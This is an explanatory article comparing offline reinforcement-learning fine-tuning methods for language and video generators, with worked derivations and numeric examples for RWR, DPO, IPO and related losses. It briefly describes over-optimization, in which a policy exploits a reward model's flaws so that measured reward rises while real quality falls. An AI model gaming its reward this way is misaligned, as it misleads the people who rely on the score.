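# Whether reward and data quality matter more than the algorithm in offline reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of generative models

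## What offline reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is and what the claim says

Offline reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a family of methods for adjusting a generative model, such as a chatbot or a video generator, using a fixed set of outputs that already have scores or rankings. The model first acquires its general abilities in pretraining, from a very large body of text, images or video. Fine-tuning then shifts it toward outputs that people prefer or that pass some test. Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning from rewards, and "offline" means that developers collect all the scored outputs before fine-tuning begins.

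Fine-tuning a model this way requires choosing an algorithm, a source of scores and a set of outputs to score. There are many algorithms to choose from, and Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 of them in a single code base. Some researchers think the field spends too much effort on algorithms, because the competing ones optimize the same objective and the reward and the data determine the result.

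### How a generator becomes a policy

In RL, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions an agent can take in a given situation. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the complete response is the action. The model is therefore the policy, a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x, written π(y | x). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that one prompt and one response make up a whole episode, since the response does not determine the next prompt. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, are also policies. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, treat each denoising step as one decision in a sequence that ends in the finished sample.

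The reward, r(x, y), is a number for how good an output is. It may come from a person, a metric, a program that checks an answer, or another model. Often developers have only comparisons: two outputs for one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, which together form a preference pair. They can turn such pairs into numbers by training a reward model, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one output is a sigmoid of the difference in rewards:

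$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%.

If training maximizes a learned reward and nothing else, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving away from it:

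$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left(r(x,y)\right) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs drawn from the policy, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all outputs. A larger β (beta) penalizes this divergence more heavily, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how much it can change to increase reward.

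The value of a KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The order above penalizes the policy for favouring outputs that the reference model rarely produces, while the reverse order penalizes it for neglecting outputs that the reference model produces often. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the reverse order for offline training because estimating it requires samples from the reference model, which an offline dataset may already contain.

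In an example from Lambert, a model writes four answers to each of several prompts, and a reward model scores them. The answers to the first prompt, here labelled A to D, score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose that these are the only possible answers and that the reference model produces each a quarter of the time. Uehara and colleagues give the distribution that maximizes the objective, called the reward-tilted distribution. It consists of the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and then rescaled so that they sum to one.

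| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at beta = 1 | Optimum at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 25% | 32% | 86% |
| B | 0.3 | 25% | 22% | 2% |
| C | 0.5 | 25% | 26% | 12% |
| D | 0.2 | 25% | 20% | 1% |

With beta at 1, the model barely changes. At 0.1, it gives answer A almost every time, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.91, or 1.51 with the two distributions swapped. Whether a small beta is wise depends on how accurate the scores are. If A scored 0.7 because of a flaw in the reward model, such as a bias toward long answers, training will lead to over-optimization, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

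### Four ways to train on the example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given outputs and uses no reward. SFT on all four answers would teach the model to produce A and D equally often. Developers can use the reward indirectly by discarding the lower-scoring answers before training. In rejection sampling, for instance, they run SFT on only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

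Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all the outputs but weights each one in proportion to its reward, or to a function of it. If the weights are the rewards themselves, A accounts for 41% of the training signal and D for 12%. If the weights are exp(reward/0.1), the shares match the last column of the table. These weights are never negative, so RWR can lower an output's probability, such as D's, only by raising the probability of other outputs.

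*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither numerical rewards at training time nor a separate reward model. The four scored answers yield six preference pairs, such as A over C and A over D. For each pair, training raises the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. A scores 0.2 higher than C and 0.5 higher than D, but each pair records only which answer won, and Lambert notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight.

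Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an online method, meaning that it learns from new responses generated during training by the model being tuned, called the policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence: developers train a reward model on preference pairs, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy under a KL penalty. PPO could therefore produce a fifth answer, E, and learn from its score. It takes more computation and engineering than offline methods, because the policy must keep generating text and a second network must estimate expected rewards. Researchers most often use PPO as the standard for judging offline methods.

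### Offline, iterative and online training

An offline method trains on a fixed dataset. It becomes iterative if developers sample new outputs from the improved model, score them and train again. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes such a cycle of generating, filtering and fine-tuning, and contrasts it with online training, which updates the model's parameters directly in response to rewards instead of in separate rounds. The same algorithm can be used in more than one of these ways. DPO is offline in its original form, but it becomes iterative when developers regenerate the preference pairs between rounds, and it also has online variants.

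These regimes differ in where their data come from. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the model being trained, or from one very close to it. A fixed dataset may start on-policy and become less so as training changes the model. A dataset's coverage is the extent to which it contains the outputs that the best policy would produce. Uehara and colleagues connect poor coverage with over-optimization. When a reward model is trained on only a narrow range of samples, its scores can be misleading outside that range, and a policy optimized for those scores then produces samples whose true reward is low.

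### The claim and the objection to it

Researchers on text-to-video generation have claimed that the offline algorithms all follow from a single probabilistic objective, so no method dominates in principle and attention should go to the properties of the reward and the data. The mathematical part of the claim is, roughly, that RWR and DPO both target the reward-tilted distribution in the table. The advice to focus on reward and data also assumes that methods with the same target perform about equally well in practice.

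Writers on language models often give the same advice without relying on the mathematics. Lambert's textbook lists many DPO variants and calls the choice among them "far less important" than the initial model and the data. But it also reports that PPO and other RL methods performed slightly better than DPO in several comparisons.

The opposing view is that algorithms with the same optimum can still produce different models. The table shows what perfect optimization would produce if the reward of every possible answer were known. Real training has finitely many examples, a model that cannot represent every distribution, and a limited number of steps, and the algorithms respond differently to these limits. DPO, for example, trains the model to widen the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. The lost probability then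 goes to answers that nobody scored. RWR avoids this failure because it only imitates, but it also cannot steer the model away from a bad answer.

Liu et al. (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, derived versions of both DPO and RWR for video generators from the same KL-regularized objective, and found that DPO did better than RWR and SFT. The mathematics is also disputed. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), DPO and the route through a reward model yield the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policies imply. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies a condition without which the two have different optimal policies. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) separates objectives that are algebraic rewrites of each other from those that differ in substance. So the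 claim of one shared objective is true of some methods under some assumptions, which need checking.

### What "matters more" can mean

People who say that data matter more than algorithms may mean that results vary more across datasets than across algorithms. They may mean that a better dataset would improve on current practice more than a better algorithm would. Or they may mean that the data set a limit on performance that no algorithm can exceed. One of these statements can be true while another is false, as the experiments of Ivison and colleagues show.

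When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, its average score across six categories of ability ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on the dataset. Changing from DPO to PPO on five of those datasets raised the average by only 0.7 points. The wide range across datasets comes partly from two datasets of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. Models trained on these two did badly on safety and had the lowest average scores, and without them the range shrinks from 9.5 points to 4.8. The comparison also sets 14 datasets against two algorithms, and the range across many options tends to be wider than the range across a few, even if the two factors are equally influential.

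The measured effect of the algorithm also depends on which algorithms are compared. On grade-school mathematics problems, Li measured a spread of 19.3 percentage points between five methods at 1.5 billion parameters. Without SimPO, a DPO variant that uses no reference model, the spread was 8.9 points. Excluding SimPO as a bad method would not be justified, because it ranked first at 7 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, the spread across all five methods was 0.54 points. A measured spread therefore describes the specific options and task tested, and a general claim about "the algorithm" or "the data" needs an argument that those options were representative.

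The gain over current practice depends on where a developer starts. Someone who already used DPO with the best of the 14 datasets, a version of UltraFeedback with separate ratings for several aspects of each response, could not raise the average score by switching to another dataset on the list, but switching to PPO raised it from 61.0 to 62.2. For that developer the algorithm mattered more, even though scores in the same study varied more across datasets than across algorithms. New data can reverse that result. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the training settings fixed, ran DPO on five open datasets, and then built a mixture of examples selected from all five. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and did better on key benchmarks.

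A ceiling is a different matter from either. If the best possible answer to the prompt in the example would score 0.95 and is not among A to D, no reweighting of those four supplies direct evidence for it. PPO might come across it by sampling, but the reward model must then score it correctly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a ceiling in mathematical form. In its model, performance grows roughly as

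$$\sqrt{\min\left(\log M,\; K\right)}$$

where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget, the distance from the reference model that training may use up. As long as log M is the smaller term, a larger budget brings no improvement. More data do help, but slowly: doubling log M means squaring M, for instance from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million. When K is the smaller term, it is the extra data that bring nothing. The formula thus makes data the bottleneck in some conditions and optimization effort in others. It does not settle the choice of algorithm, since K measures how far the policy moves and two algorithms could use the same budget well or badly.

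Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Derivations establish the methods' objectives and the assumptions behind them. Experiments that vary one factor, such as Li's on algorithms or those of Djuhera and colleagues on datasets, isolate its effect but don't show how large that effect would be if the other factors were different. Studies that vary several factors, such as the one by Ivison and colleagues, make the effects comparable and can show whether an algorithm's advantage depends on the data. Tests of transfer check whether a reward or dataset that did well on one task also does well on another, which matters to anyone choosing data based on someone else's results.

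## Theory: deriving reward-weighted regression and DPO from one objective

*Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (Furuta et al., 2024) derives RWR and DPO from one objective. Most of the steps come from an older line of work, going back at least to Dayan and Hinton (1997), that treats RL as probabilistic inference. As *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki et al., 2018) explains, one assumes that the policy succeeded and asks which actions it most likely took, instead of asking which actions maximize future reward.

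Suppose, as an example for the whole derivation, that a video generator can produce only three videos, U, V and W, for a prompt. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 1. The reference model produces the videos with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it is most likely to produce the one with the lowest reward.

### From optimal outputs to a KL penalty

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, turns rewards into probabilities by introducing a binary variable, O, that equals 1 when a decision is optimal. For a generator, O = 1 means "this output is optimal", and with beta included its probability is

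$$P(O=1 \mid x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If one output's reward is lower than another's by beta, its probability of being optimal is lower by a factor of about 2.7. The formula requires rewards of zero or less, because a probability cannot exceed one. Levine notes that this is a weak requirement, since subtracting the maximum reward from every reward doesn't change the problem. In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the three videos are optimal with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1.

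The variable O has a natural meaning for some rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With beta at 1, the probability that O = 1 is then the probability that the text is inoffensive. For other rewards, such as a score for visual quality, the exponential is a modelling choice.

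The next step is to find the probability that an output of the reference model is optimal. This requires a sum over all possible outputs:

$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The example has three terms, which give a probability of 0.38. A real generator has far too many outputs to add up. The standard remedy is to multiply and divide each term by π(y | x), the probability under the policy, so that the sum becomes an average over the policy's own outputs. Jensen's inequality then applies: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It gives

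$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left(r(x,y)\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by beta gives the familiar objective of expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. Developers add the KL penalty as a safeguard, but it also follows from probability theory if we treat the reference model as a Bayesian prior (the distribution we start from before seeing evidence) and the reward as the evidence.

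Korbak and colleagues use this result to explain why the penalty matters even when the reward is perfect. A policy that maximizes expected reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, so the generator in the example would produce W every time. This is a failure if the generator should produce varied outputs, and a more accurate reward would not correct it.

In many RL problems the environment is partly random. Levine shows that assuming success in these problems produces a policy that takes excessive risks, as if it could influence random outcomes, unless the derivation holds the environment's behaviour fixed. Text and video generators avoid this problem because nothing random happens between one decision and the next. When a language model chooses a token, that token is added to the text, and in the formulation of Furuta and colleagues, the partly denoised video that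 the policy selects is itself the next state.

### The reward-tilted distribution

The policy that maximizes the objective has an explicit formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the reward-tilted distribution, and Z(x), the normalizer, makes its probabilities sum to one. To see that it is the optimum, write the objective as a single average, of r − β log(π/π_ref), and replace π_ref·exp(r/β) with Z·π*, which is the same quantity by definition. The result is

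$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left(r(x,y)\right) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z(x), only at π = π*. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, contains this proof, as does *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which presents it as a known result. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution.

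The formula is also Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each output by the probability that the output is optimal, and then normalizes:

| Video | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| V | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| W | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products sum to Z = 2.79. The tilted distribution has an expected reward of 1.35 and a KL divergence of 0.32 from the reference model, so its objective value is 1.03, the logarithm of Z. The unchanged reference model has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so its objective value is 0.7. Producing W every time gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, which leaves 0.39, worse than no fine-tuning.

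The tilted distribution is determined entirely by the reference model, the reward and beta, so it does not depend on the algorithm. Even beta is not fully separate from the reward, since, as Levine points out, dividing by it has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. One of the main arguments Korbak and colleagues make is that choosing a target distribution is separate from choosing a method for approximating it. Developers can fail at either step. If the reward misrepresents what people want, a better algorithm will only bring the model closer to the wrong target.

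This gives a theoretical reason to care about the reward, but it does not show how large the approximation errors are in practice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in one set of training runs on language models, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little guidance on choosing training settings.

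### Deriving RWR by projection

A formula for the tilted distribution does not provide a model that generates from it. The remaining task is to find network parameters θ that bring the policy π_θ close to π*, and RWR does this with expectation-maximization (EM), a general statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step holds the network fixed and finds the best distribution without regard to whether a network can represent it. That distribution is π*. The maximization step then projects π* onto the model, which means choosing the parameters that minimize the KL divergence from π* to π_θ. Apart from a term that does not depend on θ, this amounts to maximizing

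$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(\frac{\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

The left-hand side requires samples from π*, which are unavailable, but the right-hand side needs only weighted samples from the reference model, which developers can collect in advance. The right-hand side is RWR's weighted form of SFT. In 1,000 videos from the reference model, about 500 would be U, 300 V and 200 W. Their weights are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65, so they count as 179, 292 and 529 videos, and a model trained on them with these weights learns the tilted distribution. If the videos came from another source, that source's frequencies would replace the reference probabilities in the target.

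Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, introduced RWR to teach simulated robot arms to follow a path. Their version is more general than the formula above. The weights can be any positive, increasing function of the reward, because the algorithm treats them like unnormalized probabilities. They suggested a linear rescaling for rewards within known limits and a nonlinear transformation for unbounded rewards. They used an exponential transformation and had the algorithm adjust its steepness during learning, which made learning four times as fast in a one-dimensional test.

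Their algorithm also repeats the two steps, starting each time from the latest policy. With weights of exp(r/β), each repetition reweights the distribution again. In the example, a second round changes the probabilities to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same as one round with β = 0.5. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the probability of W approaches 1. The target therefore equals π* only if training stops after one complete round or keeps the original reference model as the baseline.

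Abdolmaleki and colleagues use the same alternation for simulated robots, with an estimate of total future reward in place of r. Rewards and KL divergences have no common scale, so a good value for the temperature, which corresponds to beta, is hard to guess. The developer instead limits how far the distribution may move, and the algorithm computes the temperature at which it moves that far. In the example, a limit of 0.32 on the KL divergence would give a temperature of 1.

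### Deriving DPO by solving for the reward

DPO begins with the same formula for π* but reads it in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Anyone who knew the optimal policy could thus work out the reward, except for the term with Z(x), which is expensive to estimate. The Bradley-Terry model removes the need to estimate it. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both outputs answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. For a chosen output y_w and a rejected output y_l, what remains is

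$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The right-hand side contains no reward. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the trainable policy π_θ and adjusts θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With s_θ(y) standing for β log(π_θ/π_ref), its loss is

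$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\right)$$

The quantity s_θ acts as an implicit reward, which is why *Direct Preference Optimization* calls a language model "secretly a reward model" in its subtitle. The loss is the same one used to train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs, except that s_θ replaces the output of a separate network.

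The three videos show that this recovers the tilted distribution. Suppose that many people compare them and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. V beats U in 73% of comparisons, W beats V in 73%, and W beats U in 88%. These percentages correspond to reward differences of 1, 1 and 2. With beta at 1, DPO therefore needs log-ratios that differ by the same amounts. If the log-ratio of U is a, then those of V and W are a + 1 and a + 2, and the three probabilities must sum to one:

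$$0.5\,e^{a} + 0.3\,e^{a+1} + 0.2\,e^{a+2} = 2.79\,e^{a} = 1$$

The solution is a = −1.03. The log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and the probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, the same as in the table. The loss does not contain the normalizer, but it is still determined because a policy's probabilities have to sum to one.

Preferences don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would lead to the same percentages as 0, 1 and 2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts, so DPO does not need the absolute level.

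DPO arrives at these log-ratios by following the gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. The gradient weights each comparison by the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the opposite choice, so comparisons that the policy gets wrong count for more. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. Once W's implicit reward exceeds U's by 2, the 88% of comparisons that W won have a weight of 0.12, and the 12% that U won have a weight of 0.88. The two groups' contributions to the gradient then cancel, and the gap stops growing. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could cause the language model to degenerate.

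This recovery depends on enough comparisons to estimate the percentages, a flexible policy, and people who choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The equivalence can fail, for example, when a dataset has only one label per pair, because it then never shows that U sometimes beats W.

RWR and DPO share an optimum but reach it differently. The objective of Furuta and colleagues takes two distributions, and each derivation puts the trainable policy in a different position. Methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty, which is equivalent to minimizing KL(π_θ ‖ π*). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this kind of training as only an expectation step, carried out with a network. RWR reverses the order and minimizes KL(π* ‖ π_θ), while DPO fits preference labels. All three losses have their minimum at π* if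 the policy can represent it and the data are unlimited. Otherwise, the derivation does not guarantee that they agree.

### Replacing likelihoods with denoising errors

Both losses contain log π_θ(y | x), the log-likelihood of a finished output. A language model can compute it exactly by adding the log-probabilities of the tokens. A diffusion model can reach the same image along countless denoising paths, and the image's likelihood combines them all. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the lack of a computable likelihood as the obstacle to using DPO on diffusion models.

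The substitute comes from the way developers train diffusion models. They take an image or video, choose a noise level t, add random noise ε, and train the network to predict that noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. With suitable weights across noise levels, the average error gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, so a low error on an output stands in for a high likelihood. Developers often simplify the weights, however, and the bound then holds only loosely.

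For RWR the replacement is simple. Each training video has a weight, and the weight now multiplies its denoising error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left(w(x,y)\,\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, x, t)\right\|^2\right)$$

Here y_t is the video with noise added and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A large weight makes the error in denoising that video count more in the loss, so training makes the model more likely to generate it.

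DPO needs more steps, which Wallace and colleagues worked out in 2023 under the name Diffusion-DPO. As the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, they define the loss over the whole path from pure noise to the finished image. Sampling the path that the model would have taken to a given image is intractable, so they add noise to the finished image instead. Next, according to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Jensen's inequality supplies an upper bound on this loss that training can estimate one denoising step at a time. Standard denoising errors then replace the log-likelihoods of the individual steps. Let d(y) be the trained model's error on an output minus the reference model's error on the same noisy version of it. The loss becomes

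$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(-\beta\, T\, \omega_t\,\left(d(y_w) - d(y_l)\right)\right)$$

where T is the number of denoising steps and ω_t a weight for the noise level. A negative d means that the model has become better than the reference model at denoising that output, so −d plays the part of the log-ratio in ordinary DPO. The loss falls when the model improves on the chosen output relative to the rejected one.

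Furuta and colleagues leave out the factor T·ω_t and set beta to 5,000, following Wallace and colleagues. This is much larger than the values from 0.05 to 5 that Rafailov and colleagues tried on language models, partly because it includes the missing factor. With 1,000 steps and a weight of one, it would correspond to a beta of 5. It also multiplies very small changes in error. If the error on the chosen video falls by 0.0001 and the error on the rejected one rises by 0.0001, beta times the combined change is 1, and the implied probability that the chosen video is preferred is 73%.

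These substitutions make the result weaker for image and video generators than for language models. The algebra is exact for likelihoods, but the losses that developers minimize for these generators use bounds and approximations of them. A policy that minimizes the denoising version of DPO need not be exactly the tilted distribution, even with unlimited preferences.

### How RWR in the video work departs from the derivation

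When Furuta and colleagues run RWR, they drop the normalizer Z(x) and use the reward itself as the weight instead of exp(r/β). This is a more consequential departure from their derivation, made to stabilize training and in line with earlier work on diffusion models.

Dropping the normalizer is the smaller change. Z(x) is the same for every output to a given prompt, so removing it rescales all the weights for that prompt by the same factor and does not change its target distribution. However, prompts with high rewards now count for more in training than prompts with low rewards, which matters if the network cannot fit both equally well.

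Replacing the exponential changes the target. In the example, the weights become 0, 1 and 2 instead of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0, 0.3 and 0.4, which normalize to 0, 0.43 and 0.57. RWR now teaches the model never to produce U, whereas the derived version gives U a probability of 0.18. No value of beta can reproduce this target, because an exponential is never zero.

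| Target | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DPO and RWR as derived, beta = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| RWR with the reward as weight | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| The same, after adding 1 to every reward | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The shortcut has a precedent in Peters and Schaal, whose algorithm accepts any positive weights that increase with the reward. Weighting by r also gives the exact solution to the KL-regularized objective for a different reward, β log r, because exp(log r) = r. β then cancels out of the target, so changing it has no effect. In the example, the new rewards for V and W are 0 and 0.69, which are closer together than before, and the new reward for U is minus infinity.

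As the last row of the table shows, adding a constant to all the rewards has no effect on the derived methods, because the constant cancels in the normalizer, but it flattens the weights in the shortcut. The shortcut therefore depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary for most quality metrics. If two videos score 1.90 and 1.95, their shortcut weights differ by less than 3%, and training is close to plain SFT. Exponential weights with beta at 0.01 would differ by a factor of about 150. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant acts like a change of beta in the derived methods, but in the shortcut it leaves the target unchanged and affects only the size of the training updates.

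When the reward is a metric, Furuta and colleagues tuned both constants, trying several multipliers and several added constants from 0 to 1, and reported the best results. The multiplier mattered for optical flow, a measure of motion between frames, and the added constant mattered for metrics of how well a frame matches the prompt or appeals to people. According to the derivation, some of this tuning changed the target distribution, not just the speed or stability of training.

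When rewards are 0 or 1, the shortcut turns RWR into filtered imitation, which is SFT on the accepted videos alone, because a weight of 0 removes a video from the dataset and a weight of 1 keeps it. If a checker rejected U and accepted V and W, the target probabilities for U, V and W would be 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which are the reference probabilities rescaled after removing U. The derived version with a beta of 1 gives 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. As beta shrinks, the probability of U falls, to less than 1% at a beta of 0.2, and the distribution approaches the filtered one, so filtered imitation is the small-beta limit of RWR. Korbak and colleagues use Bayesian reasoning to derive the same kind of target for a chatbot that must never curse but should otherwise behave as before.

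This case matters because Furuta and colleagues recommend binary feedback, in which a vision-language model accepts or rejects each video. The target of their RWR is then the limit as beta approaches zero, while their DPO uses a fixed, positive beta. With metric rewards, their RWR has no beta. A difference between RWR and DPO in their experiments could therefore come from different targets as well as different ways of approaching the same target.

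## Theory: how many other methods fit a single formula

RWR and DPO both target the reward-tilted distribution when their assumptions hold. Other papers write many more methods as special cases of one formula. These methods may share an optimum, so that they would all reach the same policy given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Or they may share only notation, with different choices for the formula's free parts leading to different policies. Only a shared optimum supports the claim that the reward and the data, not the algorithm, determine the result.

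### Matching a target gap in reward

DPO widens the gap in implicit reward, s_θ = β log(π_θ/π_ref), between the chosen output and the rejected one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, also specify how wide the gap should be. A separate reward r* sets the target, and a distance D measures how far the policy's gap is from it:

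$$\mathbb{D}\left(s_\theta(y_1) - s_\theta(y_2)\;\big\|\;\eta\, r^*(x,y_1) - \eta\, r^*(x,y_2)\right)$$

The factor η rescales the target rewards. The distance can be half the squared difference between the two gaps, or a KL divergence computed after a sigmoid turns each gap into a preference probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

In the earlier example, the generator can produce only the videos U, V and W, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and beta at 1. With η also at 1, the target gap is 1 between U and V, 1 between V and W, and 2 between U and W. The tilted distribution has exactly these gaps, and each distance is zero only at that distribution. If all the targets come from one reward function and the comparisons link all the outputs, the optimum depends on the choice of target but not on the choice of distance.

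DPO uses the KL distance with an infinite target gap, which corresponds to a preference probability of 1 and reduces the divergence to DPO's loss. If voters disagree about a pair, the policy's gap stays finite, as in the derivation of DPO. But if each pair has only one label, the gap can grow without limit, and the probability of W approaches 1. Conservative DPO makes the target gap finite by assuming that each label is correct with some probability below 1.

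IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the squared distance and a target gap of 1/2 for every pair, however much better the chosen output is. If W beats V, V beats U and W beats U, with one label each, the three gaps cannot all be 1/2, because the gap between U and W is the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the gaps are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which gives U, V and W probabilities of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. U is still the most likely video, although it lost both its comparisons. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that if the reference model favours the rejected output by more than IPO's margin, the pair stays in the wrong order even when the loss is zero.

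The formula also covers REINFORCE, a simple online RL algorithm that samples outputs from the current policy and changes the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In the leave-one-out version, the baseline for each output is the average reward of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. Sun and colleagues derive this version by extending the squared distance from pairs of outputs to groups. They subtract the average implicit reward of the other outputs in the group from each output's implicit reward, and do the same for the target rewards. When the outputs come from the current policy and η is 1, the gradient of this loss is the leave-one-out gradient for the KL-regularized objective.

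If a group contains U, V and W once each, their weights before training are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, so training makes U less likely and W more likely. At the tilted distribution, the differences between the implicit rewards equal those between the real rewards, so all three weights are zero and training stops. Applying the same loss to stored outputs gives an offline method that differs from leave-one-out REINFORCE only in its data.

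SimPO fits the formula much less well. It uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward, has no reference model, and requires the chosen output to beat the rejected one by a margin. Sun and colleagues include it only when the margin is zero and the "reference model" has a log-probability proportional to response length. They acknowledge that this reference is not a valid probability distribution. Even then the match looks loose, since this reference would subtract a fixed amount per token, whereas SimPO divides by the number of tokens. The formula gives no reason to expect SimPO to approach the tilted distribution.

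PPO does not fit the formula. Its second network estimates the expected reward partway through a response, so PPO can assign positive values to some tokens and negative values to others in the same response. Reward-aware preference optimization uses one number for each complete response. The methods that do fit still performed differently in NVIDIA's own experiments.

### Earlier families of preference losses

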